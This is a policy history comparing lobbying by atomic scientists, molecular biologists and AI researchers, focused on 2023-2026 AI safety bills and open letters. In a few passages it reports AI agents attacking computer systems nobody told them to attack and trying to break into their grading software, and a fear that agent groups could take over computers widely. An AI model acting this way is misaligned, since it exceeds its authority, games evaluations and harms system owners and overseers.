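The atomic scientists were lobbying in Washington ten weeks after Hiroshima, and the molecular biologists were lobbying Congress within three years of their pause. AI researchers had little to do with Congress until 2023. In the 2010s they campaigned mostly against particular projects of their employers and for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2023 they have gone from asking for tests and licences to asking for a slower pace across the whole industry. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these requests.

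### Letters to employers and diplomats

AI researchers campaigned early on against weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 open letter on the subject, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020). In April 2018 fifty researchers pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared one of its centres was helping an arms company with such weapons. KAIST soon promised not to do such work. The same month about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract.

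AI researchers had also followed the biologists' example by meeting at Asilomar, in January 2017, to agree on principles for developing AI, which several thousand of them then signed. The principles were not binding, and no agency turned them into conditions for funding, although the NIH had done so with the biologists' 1975 statement.

Belfield gives two reasons for the campaigners' early successes. AI researchers formed an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. They were also scarce and highly paid, so their employers could not easily replace them. Scarcity gives researchers much less power over a legislature than over a company, because legislators do not employ them. Belfield also expected researchers' influence to shrink as AI became more political.

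### Three witnesses in 2023

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, made AI an urgent subject in Congress. On 25 July 2023 a Senate judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, heard three witnesses testify on how to regulate AI. They were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook; and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

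Bengio asked that organisations developing powerful AI be required to hold licences, assess possible harm and submit to independent audits. Because he expected any regulation to be imperfect, he also wanted governments to fund research on defences against AI systems that escape control, with the work done in secure laboratories under multilateral oversight.

Russell proposed that people should have a right to know whether they were dealing with a machine, and that no algorithm should be allowed to decide to kill a human being. A built-in switch would have to shut down any AI system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and regulators would recall systems that broke the rules. He argued that a developer's inability to guarantee that a system would follow these rules was no excuse for selling it.

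Amodei was most worried that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. He wanted the government to secure the supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the finished models, and to require outside testing of powerful new models before release. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to test for many of the dangers, so he also asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop better ways of measuring them.

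The two professors were asking for more than the company executive was, because a licensing agency can refuse permission to develop a system at all, whereas a testing requirement mainly affects its release. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for legislation that included licensing by an independent body, but it did not become law. Two years later they introduced a bill, S. 2938, with a compulsory testing programme in place of the licence.

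### California and New York

With Congress inactive, the first serious fight over a safety law took place in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Li feared it would discourage companies from sharing models that universities needed for research.

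Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. He asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither requires companies to get permission before training or releasing a model. Members of Congress later introduced bills that would pre-empt state laws like these.

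### The letter of July 2026

The companies' models improved over the next three years, and by the summer of 2026 the models were doing much of the work of developing their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when each new model speeds up the building of the next. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that AI company employees published on 28 July, was about recursive self-improvement.

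The number of signatories grew from 1,134 to 1,171. They wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said industry and government might need "the option to buy time", but competition prevented any single company or country from slowing down. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

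The request was modest, and a government could have met it by funding research on how to verify an agreement. The signatories did not endorse a bill, set a speed or ask for an immediate slowdown. This vagueness probably made the letter easier to sign. Those who signed included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Anthropic's chief science officer and senior people at Google. Managers and staff signed the same statement in July 2026, whereas the May–Johnson bill had divided senior physicists from junior ones.

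Some of them added personal comments, which express a wider range of views than the common text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the automation of AI research to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said coordination was necessary for survival. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the government became involved.

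An accident had already given Congress a more concrete reason to act. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack and tried to break into the software that was grading their performance. On 23 July the Washington Examiner reported a House bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill revived Russell's 2023 proposal by requiring powerful models to have a "kill switch".

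### A resignation and a week of alarm

One researcher's resignation caused far more commotion in Congress than the July letter. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, announced that he had left and given up his shares. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. One of them, Samuel Marks, thought that AI could cause human extinction "in the next few years".

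Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu privately urged House Democratic leaders to create one. Some members disliked the idea because it would take work from their own committees. The Senate had created its special committee on atomic energy within three months of Hiroshima, but by mid-September Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether he would pursue an AI committee if his party won the November elections.

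The warning also drew criticism from the senior Democrat on one committee, who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The same lawmaker favoured a select committee, partly because it would spare other members' staff from having to learn about AI.

On 12 September Amodei joined the campaign in his own name. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explained why he had rejected calls for a pause in 2023 but now wanted AI to advance more slowly. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. He thought that current models were worth studying because they could deceive, cheat and attack computers, and that a delay of a year or two might greatly reduce the risk. He also feared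 that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet.

He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that AI companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek international coordination. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours.

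### The bills before Congress

Neither house was ready to act on any of this. The House had only four working days before a six-week recess for the elections. Solender (2026) points out in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where neither party could reach that number alone. Members instead promoted bills they had already written.

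Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, S. 2938, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for risks including loss of human control. Developers would have to give the testers what they needed, and a company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Hawley presented the bill as a way to make the government's existing informal testing more dependable.

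Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a less demanding bill, which had wider support among party leaders. Large developers would publish plans for managing the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe, and the Department of Commerce would take responsibility for AI safety. In exchange, the bill would override state laws on AI development for three years. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), this pre-emption clause cost the bill support among safety advocates and some Democrats. The clause Harvard favoured had caused similar trouble in 1977. Trahan told a conference in Washington that the bill should only be a start.

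A draft under negotiation in the Senate would have traded pre-emption for stronger federal powers. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that AI companies would owe the public a duty of care, a legal responsibility to take reasonable precautions, and that the government could stop the release of a dangerous model.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted to go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which they presented on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system. Companies that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty", and people could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders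 and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Some AI researchers endorsed the bill anyway. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. Unlike the atomic scientists, who had objected to the penalties in the May–Johnson bill, these researchers supported criminal penalties that could apply to their own profession. Their support is therefore hard to explain as a defence of professional freedom.

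The bill's definitions are its weakest part. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If current models can already deceive, as Amodei argues, the bill, read literally, could outlaw products that many people use every day. Casar denied that the bill would pause all AI, but the history of Restricted Data suggests that officials and courts will have to apply the definition in the statute, whatever its sponsors intended.

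Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but would not endorse their ban and called for "a more measured approach".

### What the companies proposed

On 29 September the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Their executives continued to ask for legislation, and Anthropic wrote a bill that it circulated confidentially in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and outside evaluators would not have needed a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in a clause that Anthropic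 admitted was imprecise and promised to rewrite.

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government control over the pace of the most advanced AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested giving the government authority to block training as well as releases. This power would be much stronger than the one in the leaked draft, because some of the risk comes from models that companies use internally and never release.

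The speed limit is the most novel of the five. When a company finishes a model, it can put thousands of copies to work on designing the next one, and the next model can then do the same job faster. Amodei would make the company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model this way, which would give evaluators time to examine it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the aim as preventing "full" recursive self-improvement. A wait of that length would still permit four to six generations of models a year if training took no time at all, so the rule would not ensure that progress was slow.

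Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he thought neither achievable nor desirable. To show that Anthropic was serious, he said it had delayed training its next model by six weeks. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

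The main federal proposals stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Compulsory testing by the Department of Energy | Introduced in September 2025; not enacted |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Published safety plans; override of state laws on AI development for three years | Draft released in June 2026, later introduced; not enacted |
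| Lieu–Moran bill | Kill switch; federal power to order a shutdown | Introduced in July 2026; not enacted |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care; power to block releases; override of state laws | Reported in September 2026; not enacted |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI; new federal department | Presented in September 2026; not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation; power to block a model through a court; override of some state laws | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic promised changes |
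| Amodei's outline | Assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a wait between models, power to block training | Published on 30 November 2026; an outline without bill text |

In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley promised legislation that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, but most of his party and the White House disagreed with him (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

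### Who is against them

President Trump has been the largest obstacle. In September 2026 he called the idea that AI might take over the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president. He argued that the government already had extensive criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the country that won the race to superintelligence would simply win. Truman dropped his support for the May–Johnson bill within about six weeks of asking Congress to pass it. By December, Trump had not changed his mind about legislation, although his administration had negotiated the voluntary accord and agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

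Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, made the most direct argument against a law. He said in September that companies that wanted to slow down should do so themselves, because the country would lose its lead over China under a government moratorium. The July signatories had already argued that voluntary restraint would fail because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without the government's help. Johnson's worry about China is harder to answer with an American law alone, which is why the signatories asked for an international effort.

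Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to begin "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out rules for itself, some of which Congress could later make law. The army, rather than industry, ran the original Manhattan Project.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected to the cost of Amodei's plan. He argued that large companies with one family of models could afford the assessments but businesses that make many small custom models could not, and he called the proposal "regulatory capture". The strength of the cost argument depends on which companies Congress covers. The Obernolte–Trahan bill, for example, requires safety plans only from large frontier developers. VandeHei and Allen note that users can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards, which is a problem with exempting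 everyone else.

Some researchers reject the premise of the campaign. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has argued for years that language models lack basic parts of intelligence and that talk of extinction is far-fetched. Ng wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, because the same model can help a doctor or a fraudster. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that society would adopt AI slowly and that governments should focus on making institutions resilient. They warned that limiting who may build powerful AI would concentrate power in a few companies and make a single failure more dangerous.

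AI's progress since then has weakened the claim that language models would soon reach a dead end. It has weakened the case for resilience less, since safety rules on American companies would not stop every attacker or every foreign model. A legislator could accept that case and still require testing, but members who dislike regulation can cite the respectable experts who make it. No comparable group of physicists told Congress in 1945 that an atomic bomb could not do what its builders said, because photographs of Hiroshima had already shown its effects.

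AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group supporting candidates who favour AI safety rules. Brockman had a part in both Leading the Future and OpenAI's November proposal, which illustrates how hard it can be to tell what a company's leaders want from Congress.

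Legislators had also become tired of hearing from those leaders. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described the leaders as a growing political liability in the eyes of lawmakers and the White House. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

### A campaign without a Federation

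AI researchers have no standing membership body with a Washington office to speak for them on the control of AI, as the atomic scientists had in the Federation. Scholarly societies come closest. The Association for Computing Machinery has a policy office in Washington, and the Computing Research Association lobbies there, mainly for research funding. Both represent computer scientists in general, and neither has led the campaign over frontier AI. The Federation of American Scientists itself now works on AI policy, but as a research and advocacy organisation with a professional staff.

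AI researchers rely instead on open letters, nonprofit groups and their employers' lobbyists. Researchers can gather signatures for a letter quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,171 signatories, not far short of the 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers whose support the Federation claimed in January 1946. However, signatories have no procedure for deciding what to do next. The atomic scientists' associations could decide together whether to fight the compromise over the Vandenberg amendment, but the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* have never voted on whether they would accept three years of pre-emption in return for compulsory testing.

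Nonprofits can follow a bill through its amendments. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, helped sponsor SB 1047 in California, and the Alliance for Secure AI comments on federal bills. Their staff know how legislatures work and can criticise AI companies more freely than the companies' employees can. But these groups answer to boards and donors, so a senator cannot assume that they represent researchers. Steinhauser, for example, refused to endorse the Sanders–Casar bill, which some AI company employees supported.

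Company lobbyists have the best access to the drafting of bills. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Federation ran its Washington office largely with volunteers. Each company decides what its lobbyists ask for, and its researchers may learn the details late. For example, Anthropic's draft bill was confidential until Politico published it.

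The campaign has allies outside the profession, some of whom agree on little else. On 15 September the Pro-Human AI Assembly, a conference in Washington, featured Sanders, Trahan and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The atomic scientists' alliance was similarly mixed, but it had the National Committee on Atomic Information to supply its members with material.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any unfinished bills. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want strict rules but points out that Trump could veto them. Londono therefore recommends a light law that both sides could accept. Such a bargain would probably involve pre-emption, and AI researchers have no organisation that could negotiate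 its terms for them.

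## Whether lobbying by scientists caused the results

A sceptic could suspect that the May–Johnson bill would have failed without the scientists' lobbying, because powerful senators were blocking it for reasons of their own. A useful comparison is July 1945, when Szilard and his Chicago colleagues tried to influence President Truman and failed completely. Three months later, some of the same people helped to stall a bill that Truman had endorsed. John Simpson, a young physicist who signed Szilard's petition, became the first chairman of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago.

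### The petition of July 1945

In the first version of his petition, dated 3 July, Szilard asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. He sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded his colleagues that people condemned the Germans who had kept silent about Nazi crimes. Fifty-nine people at Chicago signed the petition. According to the Atomic Archive's note to *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, he then rewrote the text to win broader support and never submitted the first version.

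The final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, was more moderate. The signers conceded that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. They also asked him to make the decision himself and to weigh the moral responsibilities. The list has 70 names, including Szilard's, though the Arms Control Association counts 69. A few signers were prominent, such as the physicist Eugene Wigner, but many were junior chemists and research assistants.

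General Groves had insisted that the petition go through official channels, which he controlled. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its route from Szilard to Arthur Compton, then to Groves's subordinate Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves. Groves held it until August, then sent it to Secretary of War Henry Stimson, whose assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

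Two later lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date when a signer's job on the project ended. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation. Few of the signers worked on weapons after the war. Some could not get a security clearance, and others did not want to do weapons work.

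Prompt delivery would probably not have changed Truman's decision. His advisers had already heard the case for a demonstration and rejected it, and the scientists disagreed with one another. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of them that July, 46 per cent favoured a demonstration in Japan before full use of the weapon, 26 per cent preferred one in America with Japanese observers, and 15 per cent supported whatever military use would end the war soonest.

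### What had changed by October

In July 1945 a scientist could not lawfully tell a congressman that the bomb existed. At Oak Ridge the military authorities stopped people from circulating the petition because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. The bombing of Hiroshima made the weapon public, and within a week the War Department published an official account of the physics. The army's Manhattan District still warned Szilard in a letter that the end of the fighting did not alter the limits on releasing information. But the scientists mainly wanted to talk about an arms race and a bill, and they could do that using facts the government had already released.

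The scientists also had many more people to approach than during the war, when one general could keep a petition from the president. Nobody could block their access to all 531 members of Congress, some of whom were looking for reasons to oppose the bill. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) write in *Once More Into the Breach* that the physicists' wartime efforts were secret and all failed, and that success in Congress began once the public was listening. National organisations of women, farmers and trade unionists then took the scientists' case to voters.

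The request had also become easier to grant. In July the scientists asked the president to hold back a weapon during a war, while in October they asked Congress to take more time over a bill. Since so much changed at once, the comparison cannot show how much any one change mattered. But it shows that expertise was not enough, because the scientists knew as much about the bomb in July as in October.

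### Other explanations for the bill's defeat

Of the possible explanations, senators' ambition fits the timing best. *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), a brief report in New Zealand's Evening Post datelined 7 September, says that Vandenberg had already moved to create a joint committee on the bomb and that McMahon had introduced a bill. The War Department's bill reached Congress in October, and the Federation was formed in November. Both senators therefore wanted a part in atomic policy before the scientists began lobbying. McMahon was in his first year in the Senate and had much to gain from a subject on which no senior colleague was an expert.

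The same report suggests that ambition does not explain the content of McMahon's December bill. It describes his September bill as putting atomic energy under federal control and banning private exploitation, which the May–Johnson bill would largely have done too. The December bill had full-time civilian commissioners and a rule that basic science could circulate freely. McMahon would probably have sponsored some atomic energy bill without the scientists, but it is much less likely that he would have sponsored this one.

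Vandenberg's delay explains why the bill stalled in the Senate in October, but not why it stalled in the House. The House never voted on the bill, although the National WWII Museum writes that it "sailed through the House". Andrew May supported the bill, chaired the House committee considering it and had nothing to gain from waiting. He still added a second day of hearings, and his committee began to overhaul the text when, as Time reported, it was "flooded with scientists' protests". This is the clearest sign of the scientists' influence, because May acted against his own plan and no rival committee forced him to.

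Distrust of a peacetime army was constant in American politics, but it did not reliably decide votes. In July 1946, for example, the House came within nine votes of sending the McMahon bill back to committee. The scientists and McMahon directed this distrust at the specific clauses that let officers run the new agency.

Truman's reversal is harder to explain. The National WWII Museum reports that the War Department had not cleared the May-Johnson bill with the Bureau of the Budget or other agencies, so officials outside the department had institutional reasons to object. John Snyder's critical analysis came from one of these agencies. In a February 1946 letter to McMahon, published by the Truman Library, Truman credited "additional technical information and expressions of public opinion developed at the hearings". But his administration had begun to back away from the May-Johnson bill in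 early November, before the Senate committee held its first public hearing, and the letter was also a compliment to a chairman whose bill he was endorsing. It is therefore better evidence of why he came to support McMahon's bill than of why he abandoned the earlier one.

Snyder complained that the bill neglected peaceful research, and the scientists were making the same complaint. His staff could have taken it from them or worked it out by reading the bill. If they took it from the scientists, then the scientists helped change the president's mind, but if not, the bill might have lost his support even without them.

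The President and the Bomb summarises the usual view that Congress and then the president rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power, an argument the scientists' movement pushed especially hard. Most likely, the scientists prevented the House from passing the bill quickly, and senators and officials with their own motives then defeated it. Without the October protests, the House could have passed it within weeks, and Vandenberg and McMahon would have been bargaining over a bill that already had the support of the House and the president. Congress would probably still have created a commission, but one with more room for military officers.

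Some later decisions did not need lobbying by scientists. When the two chambers met to settle the final text in July 1946, Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado defended the Senate's strict limits on patents for 90 minutes, according to Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*. The blog takes the story from Miller, who reported that Millikin had studied the House's objections and decided that only the Senate's version would both protect secrecy and serve the public, which had paid for the whole field. The scientists had supported similar limits, but Millikin's own reading of the bill helped to preserve them.

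### Why the recombinant DNA bills failed

The biologists' success is weaker evidence of influence than the atomic scientists', because most bills fail and the legislation the biologists opposed had no president and War Department pushing for quick passage. It may also have failed for reasons other than lobbying. Members of Congress disagreed about pre-emption, nobody had fallen ill, new evidence on *E. coli* K-12 was reassuring, and the NIH guidelines already covered most of the work.

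Halvorson, the most effective organiser among the biologists, and Fredrickson were both willing to accept a moderate law. If Congress had been following their lead, the mild House bill should have passed in 1978. It failed along with Kennedy's, which suggests that disagreement and fading urgency would have stopped most bills whatever the biologists did. A defender of the lobbying explanation can reply that other biologists, including Berg, no longer wanted any law, and that the campaign against Kennedy's bill used up the months in which Congress was most likely to act.

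New York offers better evidence of the biologists' influence. The legislature there had already passed a restrictive bill when Zinder and others lobbied Governor Carey, who vetoed it. Neither committee rivalry nor a crowded calendar can explain that outcome. Carey may have disliked the bill anyway, but the decision was his alone, and the scientists lobbied him before he made it.

### Must scientists hold power themselves?

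*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis of the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, gives the most pessimistic reading of the atomic scientists' history. They describe how Szilard and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to give scientists more say in the Manhattan Project, to keep the bomb from being used on Japan, to convince Truman that the Soviet Union would soon have its own, and to bring about international control. All four attempts failed. Burja and Lerangis conclude that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker".

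Bohr's case is their best evidence because secrecy did not keep him from the people in charge. He met Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before an arms race began. Roosevelt sounded encouraging, but Churchill was so angry that, as Mian and colleagues recount, he suggested confining Bohr. A month after Bohr saw Roosevelt, the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched. Bohr had a Nobel Prize and access to both leaders, and his forecast proved correct, but he did not change their policy.

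Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, a review of the report written with AI in mind, accepts a weaker version of the thesis, in which leading researchers' opinions alone do not decide how governments and companies use a technology, and researchers who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with. Langosco is sympathetic to the stronger claim but not fully convinced.

The record of 1945–46 supports that caution. Hogness held no office when he helped reword the Vandenberg amendment, and neither did the scientists whose protests persuaded May to hold a second hearing. Burja and Lerangis could answer that they wrote "reliably", and that success in one winter does not make a method reliable. But they drew their cases mostly from wartime, when a few men made the decisions in secret, and a legislature gives outsiders more chances to influence decisions.

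The weaker version fits both the failures and the successes. Hogness needed Eisenhower's backing, Condon advised McMahon's committee, and lawyers in Snyder's office probably drafted the bill the scientists supported. In each case someone with formal authority had a reason to cooperate. The subject also mattered, because a general could reasonably think a physicist knew no more than he did about how to make Japan surrender, but it was harder to dismiss physicists who said a bill would drive people out of physics.

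Szilard is also the usual example of a scientist who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, commissioned Katja Grace to check the story. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings. Szilard correctly predicted the chain reaction, the bomb and its importance to the war. He patented the chain reaction in secret in 1934, but the patent neither kept the idea from others nor interested the military. His campaign to keep fission papers out of print worked better, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons released in fission. That paper led several governments to start weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

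The most important evidence here is Grace's finding about Szilard and Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt. Roosevelt responded by setting up an advisory committee on uranium, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. A scientist can get exactly the response he asked for from a president and still have little effect on what follows. An AI researcher whose testimony leads to a new committee or task force should be equally slow to count it as a result.

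### Five conditions for persuasion

Political scientists have tried to work out when expert groups succeed. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, sorted the findings of earlier studies into five groups of conditions, which Belfield applied to AI researchers in 2020. Experts are more persuasive under the following conditions:

- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
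- They have access to the main decision-makers and can anticipate what others will do.
- There are respected measurements, the problem concerns natural or technical systems more than social ones, and the experts' aims fit existing institutions.
- They act early, while people are still defining the problem, or on technical details.
- They have high professional standing and are more united than their opponents.

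The table scores the three campaigns on these conditions. A score of 2 means a campaign largely met the condition, 1 that it partly did, and 0 that it did not. The scores are a worked example and do not come from Cross or Belfield.

| Condition | Atomic scientists, 1945–46 | Molecular biologists, 1977–78 | AI researchers, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, prominent issue | 2: a new weapon that few members understood and everyone had heard of | 1: the hazard was uncertain, but public concern was fading | 2: systems nobody fully understands, and public alarm by September 2026 |
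| Access | 2: McMahon's committee, White House staff and Eisenhower | 2: the NIH's director, committee staff and a governor | 1: many hearings and meetings, but a president who calls the danger a hoax |
| Measurements and fit | 2: established physics, and a tradition of civilian authority | 1: guidelines already in place, but few direct tests of the risk | 1: good tests of some abilities, but none that measures the chance of catastrophe |
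| Early or technical stage | 1: too late for the War Department's draft, early enough for McMahon's | 2: every major bill started from safety rules they had helped to write | 1: early in 2023, but parties and companies had taken positions by late 2026 |
| Standing and unity | 1: great prestige, but senior physicists backed the other bill | 1: broad opposition to Kennedy's bill, but disagreement over whether to have any law | 1: high standing, but disagreement over both the danger and the remedy |
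| Total | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The totals are too close to explain such different results. Changing two or three entries by a point would reverse the order, and someone who knows how a campaign ended will tend to score it to fit the outcome. Belfield judged in 2020 that all five conditions largely favoured AI researchers, yet Congress had passed none of their main requests by December 2026.

The same scale is more informative about the petition of July 1945, which scores about 3. The issue was uncertain but secret, the physics was sound but the request went against war policy, and the signers had standing but were not united. Access scores 0 because Groves controlled the route to Truman, and timing scores 0 because the decision to use the bomb was nearly final. Access improved more than any other condition in the campaign that followed.

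The scores fit less well with Cross's own idea that a more cohesive group has more influence. The atomic scientists stalled the May–Johnson bill in October 1945, while Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence were publicly backing it. They lost most of their ground on secrecy the following April, when their associations had a national organisation and much less open disagreement. Unity may have helped them, but not enough to make up for the spy arrests.

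Cross also reports criticisms of the whole approach. Ronald Krebs, for example, suggests that experts may be pursuing their own professional interests, as critics say of the biologists. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts who enter politics end up bargaining like everyone else. Hogness's negotiation over the Vandenberg amendment fits that description better than the idea that experts persuade officials by knowledge alone.

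### How far three cases can go

The second hearing on the May–Johnson bill shows that scientists who hold no office can sometimes change what a committee does, and Bohr's meetings show that access to leaders does not guarantee influence. Three cases cannot show how often lobbying works or which condition matters most, because there are more possible explanations than campaigns to test them on. The campaigns are also not independent, since the biologists knew about the physicists and AI researchers know about both, and the AI campaign is unfinished.

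People remember campaigns that seemed to work, which makes scientists look more influential than they are. A group can easily be on the winning side without having decided the result. In the autumn of 2020, the roughly 250 members of the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction, which Mian, Prager and von Hippel helped to found, contacted Congress about 400 times to support extending the New START arms treaty and to oppose spending $10 million on preparing a nuclear test. The treaty was extended and the preparation was not funded. But the founders describe their work as a small part of a larger mobilisation, and Joe Biden, who favoured the treaty, won the presidency that November.

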